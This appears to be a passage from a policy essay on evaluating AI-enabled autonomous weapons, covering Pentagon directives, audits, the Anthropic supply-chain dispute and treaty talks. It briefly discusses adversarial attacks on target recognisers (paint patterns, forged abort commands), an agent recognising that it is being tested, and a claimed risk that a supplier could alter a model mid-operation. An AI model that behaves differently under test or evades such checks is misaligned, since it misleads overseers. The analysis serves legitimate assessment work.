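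Approval covers a particular version and use. The munition needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Retraining the recogniser, a winter campaign or a new paint scheme on enemy launchers could therefore require new reviews.

The directive does not define "substantially". A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service asks. Because the comparison is with the approved version, twenty small retrainings ought to count together, but someone has to track how far the recogniser has moved from that version. An enemy can repaint its launchers in a day, and the directive calls for weapons that developers can reprogram rapidly, but a large enough change sends the weapon back to the start of the approval process.

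In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews but not the testing duties in Section 3. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, contains a provision requiring the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers. Overseers would learn from the notice that the department had skipped a review, but not how the weapon performed in its tests.

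### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. No new version seems to have become public by early November, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to the rules.

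The memorandum's definitions separate the two kinds of assessment fairly clearly, though it does not prescribe the new wording. "AI security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. "Reliability" means performing as required under given conditions, while "robustness" means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. For example, a munition trained on summer fields could be reliable in summer without being robust. The definition of incident response covers "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks", so one team could begin investigating a mistaken strike before anyone knew its cause.

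The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to draft baseline security practices for AI and standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating it. The director of the National Security Agency helps lead both tasks. The agency has deep experience with intruders, but the test methods will be of limited use for weapons unless they also cover failures caused by weather, unfamiliar vehicles and badly written reward functions. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and leaves agencies to decide which tests are unnecessary.

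Supporters and critics of the rewrite disagree about whether speed will weaken the rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Gallego feared the department would change policy without considering the consequences. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the rewrite because he expected the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He wanted Congress to put the requirement for human judgement into law.

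Horowitz's argument is plausible for faults that soldiers notice. An army will not willingly keep a munition that misses launchers or attacks its own vehicles. It has a weaker incentive to find mistaken strikes on civilian vehicles behind enemy lines, especially if the munition's video link has failed and nobody sees the result.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows weapons to engage targets on their own, but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area and time of the attack, long before the munition finds a vehicle. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the text does not require this. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that someone will catch the target-recognition software's mistakes.

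The directive's scope is also disputed. Just Security has called for tighter definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing that software that combines sensor data and selects targets be treated as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the headquarters agent under the directive's testing rules. It could also greatly increase the number of reviews, since the same software may serve many weapons and change every few weeks.

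The mistaken US strike on an Iranian girls' school in 2026 lends the proposal some support. According to NOTUS, the target list had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Public reports do not establish that an AI model caused the error, but testing the weapon would not have revealed the false entry in the target list.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing procedures into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

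### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed how the Pentagon applies its policy on responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum set out the policy's six tenets, which cover oversight and testing, among other things, and encourage real-time monitoring of systems in use. In 2022, the department turned the tenets into 64 tasks, 29 of which were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

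GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, though not all were weapons. The department had 378 uses of AI in total as of February 2026.

NPR reports the ten officials' answers in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. Most reported taking at least initial steps towards following the tenets.

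Ten answers cannot support an estimate for all 378 uses. If GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence. GAO did not choose at random, so even that wide range is a best case. A random sample of ten would also miss a fault found in one project in ten about 35% of the time.

The survey is better evidence that certain gaps exist. Three officials could not say whether monitoring would continue, so at least some teams had not decided or had not told the person GAO asked. This would be a serious gap for an autonomous weapon close to fielding, because the senior reviewers have to verify that monitoring is in place. Some of these projects were in their early stages, however, and their teams may not have reached that point yet.

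The figure of six is harder to interpret because whether a team reports risks may depend on how carefully it looked for them, if it looked at all. The published answers also do not separate attacks from unprovoked errors, so readers cannot tell which kind of assessment the projects lack. GAO collected statements from officials but did not test the recognisers or try to break into them.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were understood to be important but were not binding. Directive 3000.09 has more authority over weapons, and says that AI in weapons will be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI. However, the plan doesn't constrain a project unless someone checks that the project follows it.

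The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose job is to help projects follow the tenets, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials from four parts of the department said that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

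GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, one of which is to specify which organisations handle which parts of their joint AI work.

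### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and he expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

The services run most of the tests themselves, so testing continues under a smaller DOT&E, but the office has less capacity to question test plans before trials begin and to check the results afterwards. GAO had already found that the cuts limit the office's oversight. This work is harder for an AI weapon because the reviewer has to know whether the test pictures resemble the battlefield, whether they overlap with the training data, and how many earlier versions of the model failed.

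In July 2026, DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports for security reasons. A reasonable argument for this is that someone who compares many years of reports can work out which weaknesses the military has left unrepaired, even though a single report may reveal little. AI has made such comparisons much quicker.

The restriction offers limited protection because the reports had been public for years and foreign intelligence services could have saved copies. It mainly affects people who didn't save copies, such as researchers, journalists and congressional staff starting work on a new weapon. They need reports from several years to see whether a fault keeps returning, as Patriot's identification problems did in exercises.

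Secrecy does the most harm when it covers behavioural failures. Publishing a working attack on the munition's update channel would help an enemy directly, so testers should keep it secret at least until the programme has repaired the weakness. Publishing the rate at which the munition confuses tractors with launchers is less dangerous, although an enemy that knows about errors in snow might move its launchers when it snows. The public also needs that rate to judge how many wrong attacks the military is willing to accept. GAO's 2018 review described the pattern of failures without naming the weapons or giving details that would help an attacker, which shows that a middle course is possible.

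### The counter-drone memo

In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the department to speed up approval of weapons against small drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. The memo mainly concerns protecting bases and other sites in the United States, where unauthorised drones have become more common.

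ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the new process, if another service or federal agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use that record to speed up their own decision. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, they must issue interim or conditional approvals while others complete the paperwork. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

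A weapon does not need a second safety review for the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not change the rules on when operators may use such weapons, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

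Hegseth has a sound reason to count delay as a risk. A base that waits six months for a jammer must operate without it during that time, and an approval process that records only the harm from approved weapons will tend to approve too few. Repeating the same explosive-safety test for every service is also wasteful, because a warhead's sensitivity doesn't depend on which service owns it.

Test results for a learned recogniser don't transfer as easily. Suppose a system learns to distinguish drones from birds and passes 3,000 independent trials without an error at a desert base. The upper limit on its error rate there is then 0.1%. At a second base, beside a lake full of geese, those trials provide little evidence about errors involving geese. The system, its configuration and its official use may be identical, so an official would have to decide whether the geese count as a material change.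 If the system passed 300 trials at the second base without an error, the limit there would be about 1%, which might be enough for a conditional approval with an operator watching.

Results from earlier tests against attackers can go out of date even if the weapon stays unchanged at a single base. If drone makers learn which shape or flight pattern the recogniser labels as a bird, the old tests no longer describe the weapon's performance. The memo allows approvals with an expiry date, which would at least make someone review the evidence again.

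The record-keeping rules may make officials more likely to approve. An official who refuses must write a signed explanation that goes up the chain of command, but no similar duty for approvals appears in the published summaries. Requiring officials to record why they are reusing a test result, including how the new site differs from the old one, would make the paperwork for the two choices more equal.

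Many counter-drone weapons would fall under Directive 3000.09's exemption for operator-supervised defence of bases. They would skip the senior reviews and depend on the ordinary approvals that the memo speeds up. On 5 November, Hegseth reissued the memo with a different route for legal reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The reissued memo kept the instruction to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

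### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, began over two restrictions in the company's terms, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the Pentagon published an AI strategy that, in GAO's summary, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful use of Claude.

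Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused in February. He argued that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for that use would endanger American troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability.

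The Pentagon answered that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Elected leaders and commanders, not suppliers, answer for the use of force. A restriction might also be hard to interpret during an operation, when nobody has time to negotiate over what counts as fully autonomous.

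Amodei did not say what failure rate would be low enough, and Directive 3000.09 does not specify what "sufficient confidence" requires. Without a threshold and a test on a particular weapon, neither side could show that the other was wrong about reliability. The experiments with language models give some support to Amodei's caution, since models often changed their answer to the same question about a crisis, but they do not show how a tested weapon with a narrow task and separate safety controls would perform. Amodei's claim also has little bearing on a small recogniser trained only to label vehicles, because that is a different kind of system from Claude.

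At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from military contracts. Anthropic sued the government over the designation in March. One of the laws behind the designation defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, for instance by hiding an unwanted function in it.

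The legal tool was thus designed for security failures, while Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons concerned behavioural ones. A supplier that says its model makes too many mistakes is disclosing a limitation rather than hiding a fault. The government nevertheless made a security argument, telling the court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines. A supplier able to do this would threaten the system's availability and integrity, whatever its motives. Anthropic replied that it had no such access to the models running on the military's classified networks. A technical inspection could help resolve this factual dispute by checking who can reach the model, who can send it updates and whether it works without a connection to the company.

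The first court rulings differed. On 26 March 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction against the designation and Trump's order. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law did not support treating a company as a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the government's control over military technology during a conflict than to the company's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

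In the June memorandum, the White House tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. The White House also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

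The ban on unannounced changes helps testers, who need to know when a new model has made their earlier trials out of date. A supplier usually knows more than the buyer about how its model fails, but the power to end contracts could make the supplier slower to volunteer a warning that it expects the buyer to treat as a refusal to cooperate.

### British rules and the UN talks

The United Kingdom's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI throughout British defence, so it would apply to a headquarters agent whether or not the agent counts as part of a weapon. Senior officers across the ministry are responsible for applying it, and they reported their progress in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The American directive is more specific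 about how an individual autonomous weapon is approved, since it names the officials who must sign and the changes that require them to sign again.

British policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase, like the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", allows a person's decision to come well before the attack. Neither phrase gives testers a standard for how much time an operator needs to notice an error such as a mislabelled bus.

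International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019, its members endorsed eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One is that states should consider safeguards against hacking and false data when they develop or acquire such weapons, and another is that risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment. The principles cover both attacks and errors, but they are not legally binding and set no standard that a weapon has to pass.

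The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned because of ethical concerns. Since 2023, a group of government experts has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it should be binding. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. Its mandate led to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva.

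Even a binding treaty would depend on national tests. An inspector can count launchers or missiles, but a software update can stop a weapon from waiting for an operator without changing how it looks. To check a limit on autonomy, other states would need access to the weapon's software or to trustworthy test records, and either would also help them design attacks on it.

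## An evaluation that covers both attacks and unprovoked errors

The officials who approve the munition need one set of results from testers who attacked it and another from testers who watched it operate undisturbed. The two assessments begin with different questions and also differ in most other ways.

| | Security assessment | Behavioural assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can a given enemy make the munition fail? | How often does it fail when nobody interferes? |
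| Threat model | The enemy's skills, starting access, resources and aims | None; testers describe the expected seasons, terrain and traffic instead |
| Access needed | The model file, the source code, the update channel and munitions to take apart | The finished munition, its raw camera data and the list of training pictures |
| Choice of test cases | Testers look for the worst case and adapt after each attempt | Testers fix a sample in advance that matches expected use |
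| Measure | Which attacks worked, what they cost and whether the crew noticed | The failure rate, with an upper limit |
| Independence of testers | Outsiders who get the developer's help and documents | Outsiders who keep their test pictures from the developer |
| Pass threshold | No attack within the threat model causes a wrong strike or defeats the mission | The upper limit is below a rate set before the trials |
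| Events that void the result | A new attack method, a captured munition, a leaked model, a new connection, a software change | A retrained model, a new sensor, a new season or region, unfamiliar vehicles, a software change |

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the difference between safety and security to what each profession protects. Safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system, while security engineers protect the system from outsiders. If an intruder makes the munition hit a bus, the failure concerns both professions.

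Safety specialists estimate how common a failure is, whereas security specialists often reject a defence after a single successful attack. The measures differ because an enemy can trigger a rare fault at will, as Qi and colleagues point out.

Test teams can easily make mistakes when choosing cases. A security tester whose attack partly works should change it and try again. Behaviour testers can learn about a fault by collecting more pictures of the tractors that the recogniser misidentified, but they must leave those pictures out of the failure rate because the sample would otherwise contain too many difficult tractors.

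### A plan for the munition

Kapusta and colleagues want developers to write down the claims, the kinds of evidence and the review procedure before establishing that a system is fit to field. Their framework leaves the required performance, the test methods and the responsible people to each programme. The plan below specifies these for the munition and covers flights over one region, in daylight and without snow, during the first eight weeks of use.

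| Claim | Evidence | Residual risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no attack, the munition strikes the wrong vehicle in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters on captive flights with no wrong strike, and live flights without a warhead to check the dive | A wrong strike on up to 5% of flights that pass 50 vehicles | The service's acquisition chief |
| The controller searches its whole area and never orders a dive outside it | A comparison of each path flown with the search the commander wanted, and a proof of the boundary rule | A false satellite position shifts the boundary | The commander, who can keep the area away from towns |
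| An attacker cannot load an altered model file unnoticed | Cooperative and adversarial assessments, with planted weaknesses to measure the red team's skill | Attackers more capable than the red team, and data poisoned before delivery | The official who authorises the munition's cybersecurity |
| Paint does not make the munition strike civilian vehicles | A red team designs patterns with the full model file, and testers run 300 trials with the best one | The enemy finds a better pattern | The senior reviewers, jointly |
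| A captured munition reveals no readable model within eight weeks | A laboratory team gets ten intact munitions and 16 weeks | The enemy has a better laboratory | The cybersecurity official |
| Crews do not launch it over snow or after the eight weeks | Exercises that offer crews attractive targets outside the limits | Patchy snow and wrong weather reports | The commander who orders the launch |

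The munition has to satisfy all six claims. A low failure rate in ordinary encounters does not make up for a model file that anyone can replace. If the military also wants to be sure that paint will not hide launchers, it needs a seventh claim with its own limit, because missed targets and wrong strikes cause different harm.

The first claim needs a rule for what happens after an error. Suppose the munition errs in only one encounter in 10,000, ten times better than required. It would still have about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials and failing the test. A plan that allows one error in about 4,700 trials gives the same confidence level, and this munition would pass it 92% of the time. The testers have to choose between the two rules in advance, because the usual confidence limits no longer hold if they extend the trials only after seeing an error.

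Each risk goes to someone who can act on it or who has the authority to refuse the weapon. For example, the commander, unlike an engineer at the factory, can cancel a flight when snow is forecast. The senior reviewers jointly accept the risk from paint because nobody can quantify it. Nobody in the last column represents the civilians near the target, who bear much of the risk.

Kapusta and colleagues call for a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk. For the munition, reasons to reassess would include a retrained recogniser, a new paint scheme and the first munition to land intact in enemy territory.

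A wrong strike in service should also lead to an investigation, but a single one does not disprove the first claim. If the error rate were exactly at the limit, 100 flights past 50 vehicles each would produce about five wrong strikes on average, and would produce ten or more only about one time in 40. Ten would therefore be good evidence that the rate was above the limit. A military might reasonably decide to stop using the weapon well before then. It can count only the strikes whose results somebody checks.

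To use the plan for a headquarters agent, testers would also have to estimate how often the agent recognises that it is being tested, and the claims would have to cover its memory, its tools and the messages it accepts.

### Where the assessments conflict

Suppose a red team finds a hole in the software that decodes the camera's pictures, and the supplier sends a corrected version. The new version may round brightness slightly differently, which could change a borderline vehicle's label from "tractor" to "launcher". The 3,000 trials used the old version, so their result may not hold once the patch is installed, but without the patch an intruder can still use the hole. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes this as a cycle in which fixing a safety or security weakness may accidentally create others of either kind.

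If testers kept the raw camera data, they can recover much of the evidence by running the patched software on the same 3,000 encounters. If it again makes no wrong strike, the old limit applies to the new version, provided nobody used the recordings to train or adjust it. This takes computing time instead of another season of flying. Replaying recordings does not work for the search controller, because its choices determine what the camera sees next, and a recording cannot show what the camera would have seen on another path.

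A remote shut-off link lets an operator stop a wrong attack, but an enemy can jam the link or forge its commands. If the operator stops 90% of wrong attacks when the link works, but jamming disables it on 80% of flights, the operator stops only 18% of wrong attacks overall.

The designers also have to decide what the munition does when it loses the link. If it breaks off the attack, a jammer can protect every launcher in the area, but if it continues, jamming removes the safeguard that the link provides. For a first deployment near civilians, breaking off is easier to justify, although it makes the weapon much less useful. Designers can reduce the danger from forged commands by having the link carry only an "abort" command, so that the worst a forger could do is stop an attack. If the link also let the operator assign new targets, an intruder might be able to assign them too.

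Secrecy hides weaknesses from enemies, but also from anyone else who might check whether they were fixed. The Pentagon withdrew its annual test reports from public view and moved them to an internal network, but critics said some direct links still worked, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة* (in Arabic).

Outsiders could accept more secrecy if there were enough independent testers inside. But Lebanon24 also reports that the Pentagon's test office is to oversee 152 programmes instead of 251, and that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

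Qi and colleagues recount that when the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear technology, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. If a military follows this precedent by sharing the munition's unprovoked errors and protecting the successful attacks, cleared outside testers could still examine the attacks in private. The division requires clear definitions, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security.

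Detailed logs help investigators explain a wrong strike. But an enemy who recovered a log of pictures, labels and scores could see which of its vehicles the recogniser missed, and use that to design paint patterns that evade it. The munition has to read its model in flight but not its log, so engineers can keep the log detailed and have the munition encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private key stays at the depot. An enemy who recovers the munition then can't read the log, apart from anything still in working memory. The owner still has to recover the log to use it, which is often impossible.

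### Separate specialists

Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to argue for keeping the two fields distinct. Random noise can corrupt a message in transit. To let the receiver detect this, the sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates and compares. A checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the receiver needs a code that depends on a secret key.

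Testers could apply either method to the munition's abort command. A tester who floods the link with random noise might find that the checksum rejects every damaged command and correctly conclude that the link is reliable. A security specialist would see at once that anyone with a suitable transmitter could forge the command. The two testers need different training and tools, and a person who is good at one job may be mediocre at the other.

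Another reason to keep security separate is that it has tended to be overlooked within broader safety programmes. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched one company's technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, though a word count is a crude measure. A separate security team with its own budget would be harder to overlook.

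Two competent teams can each leave the painted launcher for the other to test. Qi and colleagues note that a National Science Foundation funding programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries. That exclusion is reasonable if another programme covers the work, as DARPA's did at the time. In a weapons programme, somebody has to check that one team covers what the other excludes. Lin and colleagues argue for separate definitions and methods, but they also want an integrated approach over a system's life, so the teams would still need to talk to each other.

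### One assurance case for both

Kapusta and colleagues propose combining the evidence on safety, security, performance and law in one argument. A reviewer could then see that nobody had tested the munition against paint, because the claim about paint would have no evidence to support it. They also expect this to save time, because offices that work separately may repeat tests or ask the developer for several slightly different reports on the same system. Separate offices also use different words, so a safety engineer may record a "hazard" and a security specialist a "threat" without noticing that both words refer to a recogniser that confuses buses with launchers.

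A joint case also makes it easier to keep a defence that serves only one purpose. Qi and colleagues cite work showing that a defence may fail against a determined attacker and still make a model more resistant to ordinary disturbances such as noise and blur. A security team working alone might discard such a defence. In a joint case, the munition's developer could keep it because it helps in bad weather, without claiming that it protects against attacks that use paint. The White House's June memorandum takes a similar approach. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that one of the memorandum's four pillars, "assurance", covers both reliable AI and protection from unauthorised interference.

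Because a single document ends in a single verdict, strong results in one half could outweigh weak results in the other. An official under pressure may read "3,000 trials without an error" and pay less attention to the red team that made the system fail in an afternoon. One office would also control the argument, and whoever writes a case for approval will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Safety engineers have an established way to counter this. They record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and the writer has to answer each one or leave it visibly open.

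Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs more detail before programmes can apply it. The argument for combining the assessments rests on examples and on experience in other industries, since nobody has assessed the same weapon both ways and compared what each missed. In the meantime, a sensible arrangement is one written case with two teams and two thresholds, where either team can stop the approval. This costs little more than separate assessments and makes someone responsible for the claim about paint.

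### Developers' red-teaming

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to a different kind of merger, in which an AI company's own evaluations replace defence testing. They focus mainly on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents.

Khlaaf and Myers West object partly because AI companies use established terms for different practices. In cybersecurity, a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack. At an AI company, red-teaming usually means prompting a model for harmful answers and using them to improve its safeguards, without testing it for a particular mission, place or operator. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West think it likewise makes no sense to certify a model for command and control based on puzzles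 and general tasks.

Khlaaf and Myers West also ask who decides how safe is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk, thought that in a democracy technical experts should only calculate the risk, and public institutions should decide how much to accept. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risk people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now choose both the test and the acceptable result, even though they profit when their systems pass. Company secrecy and military classification keep others from checking the results.

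Industry already has scales for such limits. One of them, the safety integrity level, grades a protective function by how often it fails when needed:

| Level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

If the protective function is "do not strike the wrong vehicle", the munition's limit lies on the border between levels 2 and 3. Demonstrating even the minimum performance for level 4 would take almost 30,000 trials without a failure. A military can use the scale to specify the performance it wants in ordinary encounters, but the scale does not account for an enemy who chooses the encounter.

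A defender of the companies can reply that developers know their models best and have access that few outside testers get. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, proposes that developers and the Pentagon design the tests together. They would score a model against the conditions of a mission and accredit it only for particular uses. This proposal includes most of what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for about context, but developers would still help choose the standard their models are judged by.

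The same piece argues that safety and performance don't conflict, because the most accurate model is the safest. That may be true for errors in ordinary use, but it isn't true for attacks. Adversarial training has made models harder to fool, but it has also led them to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Khlaaf and Myers West go too far, I would think many commanders would say, in rejecting average human performance as a yardstick.

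They argue that AI fails differently from people and less predictably, which is a good reason not to rely on an average alone. But a commander who refuses the munition will use something else, perhaps artillery or a piloted drone, and needs to know whether that would hit fewer buses. The comparison can therefore help the commander choose a weapon, even if it doesn't set the limit.

For a buyer, the developer's results are best used as leads for its own tests.

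### Weapons that no test can clear

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes ICRC official Cordula Droege: "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems." The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, goes further and sees the lack of evidence as a reason for a moratorium on military AI until rigorous assurance exists.

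The limits of testing are much of what makes the ICRC's position persuasive. Testers know the right answer for the munition, because someone can walk up to a vehicle and see whether it is a launcher, but they often don't know it for a weapon that targets people. The law of armed conflict protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and it removes a civilian's protection while that civilian takes a direct part in the fighting. A camera records posture and equipment, not legal status, and trained observers may disagree about the same footage. More trials will not produce an error rate if nobody can tell which strikes were errors.

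Unpredictable weapons raise a similar problem. Testers can sample a weapon's behaviour only if they can describe the conditions it will meet, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions they did not anticipate. Every copy of the model may also share a fault, so one that testers miss can recur thousands of times before anyone finds it. Droege warned that such weapons would be much harder to regulate once they had spread.

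Cummings accepts that AI-enabled weapons carry the highest risk, but favours rigorous governance and testing over outright bans because AI has so many civilian uses. She still considers generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons. States that oppose a treaty can also argue that an enemy might ignore it and that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance.

These replies work better against a general moratorium than against the ICRC's proposal. A moratorium on all military AI would also stop software that schedules lorry repairs, where errors do little harm and are easy to notice. The ICRC's prohibition would cover weapons for which testers may be unable to define success. The munition, which targets vehicles, would probably come under the ICRC's proposed restrictions instead. Its limits on area, weather and weeks of use are examples of such restrictions.

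The treaty conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

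### When delay also costs lives

Delaying the munition carries a risk, as delaying a base's jammer does, because troops fight without the weapon while the tests continue. The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, goes further. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

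The argument is sound in form, and a simple comparison shows what it depends on. Let V be the lives the weapon would save each week compared with what troops use now, and T the number of weeks the remaining tests would take. Let q be the chance that those tests would find a serious fault, and H the lives the fault would cost before someone noticed it and withdrew the weapon. Fielding the weapon at once saves lives on balance if:

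V·T > q·H

Suppose the weapon saves two lives a week and the tests take ten weeks, so that 20 more people die if the military waits. If the tests have a 30% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, skipping them leads to 15 deaths on average, and the military should field the weapon now. If nobody examines the strikes and the fault kills 100 people before anyone notices, skipping the tests leads to 30 deaths on average, and the military should wait. The comparison leaves out a lot, including the extra time an enemy has to study a weapon fielded early. It also gives civilian deaths the same weight as soldiers' deaths, which an army may not do.

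Early fielding is easiest to justify where H is small. A counter-drone system that guards a base while an operator watches is a good candidate, because people on the base will probably notice if it fires at a bird. The munition is a poor candidate because it strikes behind enemy lines, often after its video has failed, so its owner may never learn that it hit a tractor instead of a launcher.

Hurried testing may also reduce the benefit. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* warns that operators learn to distrust a model, and then work around it, if nobody has identified how it fails. Operators can also trust a system too much, as the Patriot crews did. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and it set up a board that can waive testing requirements not laid down by law. Directive 3000.09 is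 department policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules for weapons unless Congress puts them into law.

The same article reports that US forces used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, an error rate of 1% would mean about ten wrong targets a day. Speed therefore increases both the lives saved and the harm from an undetected fault.

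Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want weapons quickly, was among the states that supported a treaty protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua. This is weak evidence about testing, since a protocol might not affect most of Ukraine's drones, but it does show that a country at war can be willing to accept legal limits.

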